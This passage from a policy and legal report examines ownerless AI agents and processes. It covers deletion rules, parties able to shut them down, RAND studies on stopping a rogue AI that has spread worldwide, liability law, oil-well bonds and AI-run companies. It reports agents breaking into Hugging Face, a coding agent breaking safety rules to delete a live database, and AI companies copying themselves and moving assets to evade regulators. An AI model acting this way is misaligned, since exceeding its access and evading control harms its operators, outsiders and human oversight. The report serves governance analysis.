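| Agent with an AI key, medium-confidence flag | 2/3 | $15,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $1,667 | Delete |
| Payroll agent with an AI key, high-confidence flag | 6/7 | $15,000 | $1,000,000 | $12,857 | $142,857 | Keep |

The estimate of *p* is often the weakest part. The idle server's threshold is 76%, but six correct flags out of seven are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%.

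Suspension makes a precise *p* less important because a mistaken suspension costs so little. If suspending the second server by mistake would cost $200, the right-hand side falls to $67, and the company should suspend it. Silence then provides evidence. If a live owner would complain within the waiting period with probability *c*, the probability that the server is ownerless after no complaint is

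*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

With *p* = 2/3 and *c* = 90%, the probability that the server is ownerless is about 95%. But a suspended server also does less harm. If it now costs only $100 a year in storage, deleting it still fails the test, because the expected saving is $95 and the expected loss is $238. The company should wait until about 98% of live owners would have complained. The probability is then 99%, and the expected saving of $99 exceeds the expected loss of $50.

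The rule leaves out the harm that removing an ownerless process often does. The Second Sight implants were still helping patients see when they no longer had a functioning maker. In such cases, finding a new owner is better than deletion. A company will delete too little if it counts only its own losses in *H* and not the harm an abandoned agent could do to outsiders.

### Who can act outside the owner's systems

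A company can apply this rule only to systems it controls. If a process runs elsewhere and its owner is unknown or gone, other parties may be able to stop it.

| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Switch off the machine or close the account | The process may have copies elsewhere |
| Bank, exchange or stablecoin issuer | Refuse or freeze payments | The process can use a less strict service |
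| Domain registry | Suspend a name or redirect it to a sinkhole | Some programs use IP addresses or a blockchain instead |
| Rival who captures it | Shut it down, or use it | The new operator may be worse than none |
| State | Order the others to act, or seize equipment | Jurisdiction ends at the border |

The host has the most direct control over an ownerless process, but it may have no reason to look for one. Moyo (2026) reports in *‘Agents find a way’ as AI attacks evolve* that OpenAI's agents took over an application that a Modal customer had put on the open internet without a login and designed to run code from anyone. Strangers' code was therefore normal there. Protected hardware makes inspection harder because not even the host can see what an agent inside it is doing, as Hu and Fangting point out. The host can still cut the power, but the agents that Qu and colleagues describe could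 pay for another host.

Payment firms can cut off that money. Banks can halt transactions and freeze accounts, and governments already use this power against money laundering. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) observes that cryptocurrency payments escape this control, but that some control remains where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money or goods. Companies that hold customers' keys, and issuers of stablecoins (tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar), can also block funds. An agent can avoid these controls by choosing services that have lax identity checks or operate in countries without regulation. This would still raise its costs, which matters if it barely covers them.

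Rivals often have the strongest motive to take over an ownerless process. A criminal can claim an abandoned command server by the same method that Sekoia used against PlugX, so a system that makes takeover easy for defenders also helps criminals.

States have the widest powers. They can compel hosts, banks and registries within their borders and sometimes act directly, as the FBI did with PlugX, but they need cooperation for anything that crosses a border.

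### An AI that has spread worldwide

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has studied the extreme case, in which an AI system has copied itself around the world and threatens people on a large scale. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three responses that the United States might conceivably carry out alone and at short notice.

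The most destructive way to stop an escaped AI is to detonate nuclear warheads in space, sending out electromagnetic pulses that might destroy electronics on the ground. A strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so hitting a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 detonations. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, and large computing centres may be similarly shielded. The pulses would also damage the power grids that people need to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for the start of a war.

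Shutting down the internet would slow the AI's spread. The largest network operators could all withdraw the announcements that tell traffic where to go, but many of these operators are outside the United States. The root servers of the Domain Name System are an easier target, because nine of the 12 organisations that run them are American. However, other servers keep copies of their records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and the AI could use numerical addresses instead of names. Physically disconnecting the internet is impractical because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables in use or planned. At best, these methods would contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it from each machine without the internet to help them coordinate.

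The remaining option is to release other AI programs. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves everywhere and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, while "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete its copies. Vermeer considers these relatively more likely to work but highly speculative. A hunter/killer capable of defeating the rogue AI might be too independent to control. Vermeer also treats an off switch for the vermin as optional, since the rogue AI could find and use it. This remedy might therefore leave another ownerless process that spreads by itself.

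He concludes that no existing tool is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning together before a crisis. His study leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, so his pessimism applies to an AI that has already spread. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater are more hopeful about safeguards in general, because even a superintelligent system would face the limits of physics and computation.

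### When nobody knows whose it is

RAND also ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times from spring 2025, with about 50 participants in all. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, in which current and former officials, analysts and others played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread worldwide.

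Participants wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they would treat it as an act of war and mobilise to deter a move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The government could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so participants wanted a quick and reliable way to find an AI agent's origin or owner, and to tell an accident from an attack.

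They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Isolation, like suspension in a company's cloud account, can limit the damage before anyone identifies the owner, as it did at Hugging Face.

An exercise like this shows what experienced people would ask for, but it doesn't test whether those measures would work. Still, the attribution problem it describes is real. OpenAI took more than a week to connect the Hugging Face break-in with its own agents. In a crisis like the one in RAND's exercise, governments might have blamed the wrong attacker and chosen a response by then.

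### Misuse of the power to reclaim

Anyone who can reclaim ownerless processes can also stop processes that have owners. Atlassian's script did this by mistake, and an intruder with access to the same deletion program could have done it on purpose. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the script followed a normal procedure. The first customer complained eight minutes after the script started. At a steady pace, it would have deleted about 300 sites by then. Deleting at most 30 sites at a time and checking after each batch would have caught the mistake much sooner. Atlassian (2022) reported that it had reduced the number of services able to delete things and was planning a delay before site deletions.

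Exemptions can also be abused. Janitor Monkey let users exempt a resource through a simple web interface. An agent with access to such an interface could exempt itself from every clean-up, so an exemption should expire unless a named person renews it. Someone who can intercept the warning emails can also get a rival's project deleted without the owner's knowledge.

The power to shut down machines remotely becomes more dangerous as it covers more of them. In two of RAND's four runs, participants raised security and civil rights concerns about building shutdown switches into networked products. A government could use the switches against protesters' phones as easily as against infected robots, and a hostile AI that gained control of them could attack many machines at once. Vermeer finds a similar weakness in a system meant to make internet routing more secure. The system depends on cryptographic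 keys held by five regional registries, and anyone who gained control of those keys through theft or coercion could redirect or block traffic in the networks that rely on them.

Requiring two independent parties to approve each large reclamation would make misuse harder but would slow an emergency response. Letting a single party suspend processes but not delete them is a reasonable compromise for most systems. It is less safe for a hospital or a power grid, where a few hours of suspension could kill people even if every machine resumes afterwards.

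## Who is liable when no owner can be found

Stopping an ownerless process prevents further harm, but anyone who has already lost money to it will want compensation. The law's starting point is that people and companies are responsible for the tools they use, including software that chooses its own steps. Suppose the wholesaler's stock checker misread a supplier's catalogue and cancelled a large order. The supplier could seek compensation from the wholesaler, even though the analyst had left, because the company deployed the agent and still exists.

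The claim becomes much harder if the company has dissolved, a private owner has died, or nobody can establish who deployed the agent.

### Routes to a defendant

In a negligence claim, the supplier has to show that someone owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and so caused the loss. If the principal was careless while alive, the supplier can usually claim against the estate. But executors share out an estate within a year or two, and the agent may do its damage later. It is also unclear who was careless after the death. An heir who had never heard of the agent probably had no duty to look for it.

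An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer took every reasonable precaution. This rule would suit AI agents because the victim would not have to explain what went wrong inside the software. However, it assumes that the employee is a person who can commit a wrong, so courts would have to extend it to software by analogy. It also applies only if an employer exists when the wrong occurs.

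Product liability applies to the maker, who may still be in business after the principal has gone. But the victim must show that the product was defective, and an abandoned agent may have no defect. If it is still working as designed a year after anyone wanted it to, the fault lies with whoever left it running.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. It allows member states to pay victims from a compensation scheme when the liable companies are insolvent or have ceased to exist. But it protects only individuals who suffer injury, damage to their property or loss of personal data, so it would not compensate a supplier for a cancelled order.

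| Route | What the victim must show | What a missing principal removes |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty, a failure to meet it, and a loss that resulted | The person with the duty, and often the records of what they did |
| Employer's liability | A wrong in the course of work for the employer | The employer, and the working relationship |
| Product liability | A defect that caused the harm | Little, if the maker survives; everything, if the principal wrote the agent |
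| Hacking law | Usually knowledge or intent | The only mind that could have had either |

Sometimes the principal exists but nobody knows their name. An American court may let the victim sue an unnamed "John Doe" and order hosting and payment companies to hand over records that could identify the defendant. Other claims can be brought against property instead of a person. A creditor in a shipping dispute can have the ship arrested, and the US government can bring a forfeiture case against a sum of cryptocurrency. These cases depend on the court being able to take control of the property, which it cannot do with a wallet whose secret key has been lost, even if it knows the balance.

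### Who answers for a rogue agent

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 made liability for AI agents a political question. The office of US Rep. Ted Lieu argued that the same acts would have been a felony if a human had committed them. In early August, Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody could yet say who was liable.

The difficulty is greatest in criminal law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute, requires proof that the defendant acted knowingly or, for some offences, intentionally. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's analysis, distinguishes three cases:

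- A user tells an agent to break into a system. The agent is the user's instrument, and the user is guilty in the ordinary way.
- A user gives a vague goal to an agent with known hacking skills. The case turns on whether the break-in was foreseeable enough to count as the user's knowing act. Courts also treat people who deliberately avoid learning the facts as if they knew them.
- An agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator could have anticipated. Proving intent is then very difficult, unless there were earlier warnings or someone had switched off safety controls.

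OpenAI's case looks closest to the third, with some of those complications. The company had reduced its models' safeguards for the test, and one of its teams had noticed the unauthorised message board in May. A prosecutor could use both facts, though neither shows that anyone at OpenAI knew the agents would attack another company.

Civil courts have more room to assign liability. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon sued over an AI browser that entered customers' accounts with passwords they had supplied. Amazon had expressly withdrawn permission, and the access allegedly continued. Alston & Bird report that the court granted a preliminary injunction and focused on the withdrawal of permission, without asking whether a person had directed each visit. The injunction is on hold during an appeal. If other courts follow this reasoning, a victim could put a company on notice and then hold it responsible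 for what its agent does next, but this would not work if the principal is dead.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, rejects the idea that an agent is an independent actor. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan reports the remark in *A view from DC* and adds that Ferguson saw no need for new laws until existing ones had proved insufficient. Two weeks earlier, Ferguson's predecessor Lina Khan, a Democrat, had called for enforcing existing law against AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026).

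Ferguson also promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports him saying that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it following its instructions. That claim is too general. In Brinsa's own example, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, broke explicit safety rules and deleted the company's live database in about nine seconds. But the agent used an access token that someone had left in a file, and people had set up the system in a way that gave it the access it needed. Ferguson's conclusion that a company should answer for its agent therefore holds in that case too.

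Ferguson's position is also narrower than it sounds. In 2024 he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, because he thought a provider should be liable only if it knew or had reason to know that a customer would break the law. Brinsa notes that no statute or court ruling supports Ferguson's Austin remarks. The week after those remarks, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly suited to agents because those laws depend on a person's intent. Zweifel-Keegan concludes that consumer protection law may reach further than criminal law here.

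Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rule is useful against a company that blames its agent. Like Ferguson's argument, though, it determines which of the available parties should pay, so it doesn't help when no party is available.

### Tornado Cash

American courts have considered code that no one can own or control. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that mixes cryptocurrency from many people, so observers cannot easily match deposits with withdrawals. North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money, so the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, prohibited Americans from using it in August 2022, and six users sued.

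OFAC relied on a 1977 law that lets the president block property in which foreigners have an interest. On 26 November 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled that the law did not cover Tornado Cash's immutable contracts, as Levin, McDonald and colleagues, in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions*, explain. The argument has three steps:

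1. Property must be capable of being owned.
2. An owner can control a thing and exclude others from it. Tornado Cash's developers had irrevocably given up control of these contracts, so no one, including them, could do either.
3. The contracts are therefore not property, and OFAC cannot block them.

600 Camp's *What is "property"?* (2024) adds that the contracts also fell outside the Treasury's own broader definition of property, which includes contracts and services. The court found that a smart contract without an operator is neither an agreement between two parties nor a service that anyone performs. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025.

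The ruling interprets one statute, which Congress could amend, and it does not decide whether a victim of such code could sue its developers. The law firm BCLP points out that the ruling probably doesn't protect the many decentralised organisations that keep some control over their software. Developers therefore have an incentive to destroy the key that lets them fix mistakes, because keeping it leaves the code open to sanctions.

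Destroying the key did not protect the developers. Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's founders, went on trial in New York in July 2025. Prosecutors stressed what he and his partners kept doing after the contracts became immutable, such as running the website through which most people used them. On 6 August, the jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions, so prosecutors could try him again on both. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

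A Dutch court had already sentenced another developer, Alexey Pertsev, in May 2024 to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. He argued that he could not be responsible for software he did not control, but the court rejected this because he had helped design it that way. Pertsev appealed.

Both prosecutions depended on finding the people who had built the software. If the founders had died in 2021, the contracts would still have mixed stolen money, OFAC would still have lost its case for the same reason, and prosecutors would have had no one to put on trial.

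### Estates, strays and wild animals

When someone dies without a will or relatives, the estate usually passes to the state. In England, the Crown also receives the property of dissolved companies, but it can disclaim anything that would cost more than it is worth. A dead trader's server might therefore pass to the Crown with the rest of the estate, and the Crown could decline to run it or take responsibility for it.

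Animals are a closer comparison because they act by themselves. Hu and Fangting describe three legal categories of animals. A wild animal belongs to nobody until someone captures it. The owner of a domestic animal is liable for the harm it does. Governments decide case by case how to treat feral animals, the descendants of domestic ones that escaped. In the United States, for example, the law protects feral horses as heritage, while states try to eradicate feral pigs as pests. Hu and Fangting conclude that nobody is liable for the harm a feral animal does, and that the same would be true of an agent without a principal.

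English law offers a better model in the Animals Act 1971, under which a keeper who loses or abandons an animal remains its keeper until somebody else becomes one. If the same rule applied to agents, a company could not avoid liability by forgetting its stock-checking agent or deliberately abandoning it. The company would remain liable until another party accepted the agent.

Under the same Act, someone who takes in an animal only to prevent damage or return it to its owner does not become its keeper. A similar exemption would help an honest hacker who removes money from a flawed contract, or a cloud provider that isolates a suspicious agent and doesn't want to become liable for what it does.

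Councils in England must hold a stray dog for seven days before they sell it, give it away or put it down. This resembles suspending a process before deleting it, and it works because a dog can be in only one place. Hu and Fangting observe that a state can always kill a dangerous animal, but nobody can delete an immutable contract. Such a contract has to be controlled through its surroundings, for example by having websites stop listing it.

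Continuing liability is of little use if the last keeper is dead or bankrupt. The oil industry has tried to solve this by collecting the money in advance.

### Oil wells and the price of walking away

When an oil well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it with cement and restore the land. An unplugged well can leak methane and contaminate groundwater for decades. Because operators may go bankrupt before plugging their wells, American governments require them to post a bond, a sum that the government keeps if the operator fails to do the work.

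For more than half a century, the minimum bond on federal land was $10,000 for one lease, or $25,000 for all of an operator's leases in a state. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office found that bonds averaged $2,122 per well and estimated that cleaning up a well cost between $20,000 and $145,000. Raimi, Krupnick and colleagues (2021) examined about 19,500 wells and found a median cost of $76,000 for plugging the well and restoring the surface. The average bond would have covered less than 3% of that median cost.

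The gap exists partly because governments set the minimums in fixed dollars and let inflation erode them. A statewide bond also costs the same however many wells it covers, so an operator with 100 wells could have set aside as little as $250 for each. Companies also sell ageing wells to smaller firms that are more likely to fail, or postpone the expense by classifying them as temporarily idle for years.

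A small bond barely affects the decision to abandon a well. An operator with little else to lose will walk away if

*B* < *C*

where *B* is the bond it would forfeit and *C* is the cost of the clean-up. A 2024 federal rule raised the statewide minimum to $500,000. For the operator with 100 typical wells, *C* is about $7.6 million, so even the new minimum leaves $7.1 million for someone else to pay.

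When no owner can be found, taxpayers usually pay. In 2021, Congress set aside $4.7 billion for orphaned wells, enough to clean up about 62,000 at the median cost. States had already documented well over 100,000, and the true number is much higher because nobody recorded many of the older ones.

### What a bond for agents would have to cover

A company could post a similar bond before it starts an agent that might run for years. Some of the costs the bond would cover are predictable. If the principal disappeared, someone would have to trace the spawn tree and stop it, and perhaps keep an essential service running while customers found a replacement. If the tracing took 40 hours at $150 an hour and the service ran for another 90 days at $30 a day, the bond would need to cover $6,000 + $2,700, or $8,700.

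The damage an agent might do is much harder to cover. Using the earlier figures for an agent that holds a key to an AI service, a 5% chance of a $300,000 bill adds an expected $15,000, which brings the bond to $23,700. But that bond would be $285,000 short if the bill arrived. The clean-up cost of an abandoned well has a fairly narrow range, because the well stays where it is and rarely causes such unpredictable damage.

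Pooling the risk would reduce the amount each principal has to set aside. If 1,000 principals each face the same 5% chance independently, about 50 claims should arise, and a fund able to pay 64 would be enough about 98% of the time. Each principal would contribute $19,200 instead of the $300,000 needed to cover the loss alone. But the failures might not be independent. A flaw in one widely used model could affect hundreds of agents in the same week and empty the fund.

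The mistakes in oil bonding suggest rules for agent bonds. The size of the bond should depend on what the whole spawn tree can spend and reach, because a flat sum would let a principal start thousands of sub-agents under one bond. The bond should rise with costs, and a new owner should have to post one before taking over. Regulators would also need a test for when to return the money. A plugged well is easy to inspect, but proving that a spawn tree has stopped requires reports from every service it used, and many services cannot yet supply them.

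A cloud provider or bank could require a bond before providing service. People who build agents to evade control would go elsewhere, so a bond would mostly address neglect. It would also burden hobbyists and small firms, which is a reason to exempt agents that cannot spend money or start long-lived processes.

### Companies run by AI

Another way to ensure there is a defendant is to allow lawsuits against the agent or a company it manages. A company can already own property and be sued, and it continues to exist after its founder dies.

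*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues for "A-corps", companies that would each represent anything from a single AI instance to many copies of several models. A victim who could not tell hundreds of short-lived agents apart would deal with one lasting company, and could trace it to a responsible human. The company's owners could lose their investment. Peter Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have argued separately that giving AI systems some rights could make people safer.

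*From Slaves to Synths* (2026) objects that legal personality could let people hide behind artificial entities. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. Ordinary companies can also be empty shells, but their decisions eventually lead back to people. Hu and Fangting similarly argue that recognising an ownerless agent as a person would ratify its separation from any principal.

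Copying makes liability even harder to enforce. *Human Indignity* (2018) quotes earlier legal scholarship on companies controlled by algorithms, which noted that some places register a company within an hour for as little as $70. An algorithm could set up copies of itself in three countries, and an order to dissolve one or seize its assets would not affect the others.

Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre have developed the argument for what they call machine corporations, or M-corps. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes their scenario, in which thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group files court challenges and moves that company's assets to sister companies, including new ones created to hold them. There is nobody to imprison, and proof of intent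 may be buried in millions of pages of the agents' reasoning.

The economics resemble those of an oil company with a small bond. Breaking the law pays when

*G* > *q* × min(*F*, *W*)

where *G* is the gain, *q* the chance of being caught, *F* the fine and *W* what the company still owns when the fine falls due. With a gain of $1 million, a 20% chance of being caught and a $10 million fine, the expected penalty is $2 million, which should deter a company that can pay it. If the company has moved all but $500,000 to its sisters, the expected penalty is $100,000. A human manager would also have to consider prison, which moving assets does not avoid.

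Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable person who has real control over it and is responsible for what it does. They also propose a registry that ties each agent to a human supervisor, a ban on reasoning that people cannot read, and banking rules that could cut M-corps off from money. Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre have not worked out how to stop people from taking payment to act as the accountable human, or how far one country can restrict companies formed in another. Human-run groups already use shell companies and hired directors in a similar way, so M-corps would make an old form of evasion faster and cheaper.

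*This US state wants to let AI set up and run* (Cawley, November 2026) reported a plan for AI-run businesses with "only a single human needed". A draft law in Delaware, where many American companies are registered, roughly fits this description. It would create a type of company called an artificial intelligence company (AIC), managed by an AI agent within a supervised trial. According to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*, Delaware's secretary of state and John Nay, founder of the legal AI company Norm Ai, set out the plan in July. They argue in Fortune (2026) that without an accountable legal home in the United States, such businesses will move offshore and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* notes that both have a conflict of interest, since the secretary of state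 would run the scheme and Nay's company is helping to build it.

The June version of the bill, Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), deals directly with several of the problems above:

- **Intent.** The law would presume that an agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences.
- **Money.** The owner must keep the AIC adequately funded, including a minimum amount of cash set by the state. If the AIC is underfunded, the owner loses an important protection against liability for what it does. Fraud, wilful lawbreaking and knowingly letting it stray outside its stated purpose also expose the owner.
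- **Copying.** An AIC cannot own another AIC, and a committee has to approve each application to the trial, so an agent could not register a thousand sister companies overnight.
- **Abandonment.** An AIC has exactly one owner, known as its member. If the member dies, dissolves or goes bankrupt, its membership ends automatically, and an AIC without a member must wind up its business.

These rules address much of Hoel and Aguirre's case within Delaware, but they would not apply to a company in the Marshall Islands. The required cash is also weaker security than a bond, because it stays in the company's accounts, where a bad week of trading could use it up before any victim makes a claim.

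The human in the plan may also have less control than the headline suggests. During the trial, the member must be a Delaware company or similar entity, which names an individual to act for it. If that individual dies, the member still exists and the AIC continues to operate. The AIC owes a $1,000 annual tax and loses its registration after three years without payment. This works as a very slow check that a human is still involved, but the agent could pay the tax itself.

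If the member disappears, its legal representative may wind up the AIC, or a court can appoint a receiver to do so. Each applicant must swear that it can shut its agent down, but the bill does not require it to give anyone else the means to do so. An AIC could therefore be legally dissolved while its agent kept signing contracts, until the receiver found someone who knew how to stop it.
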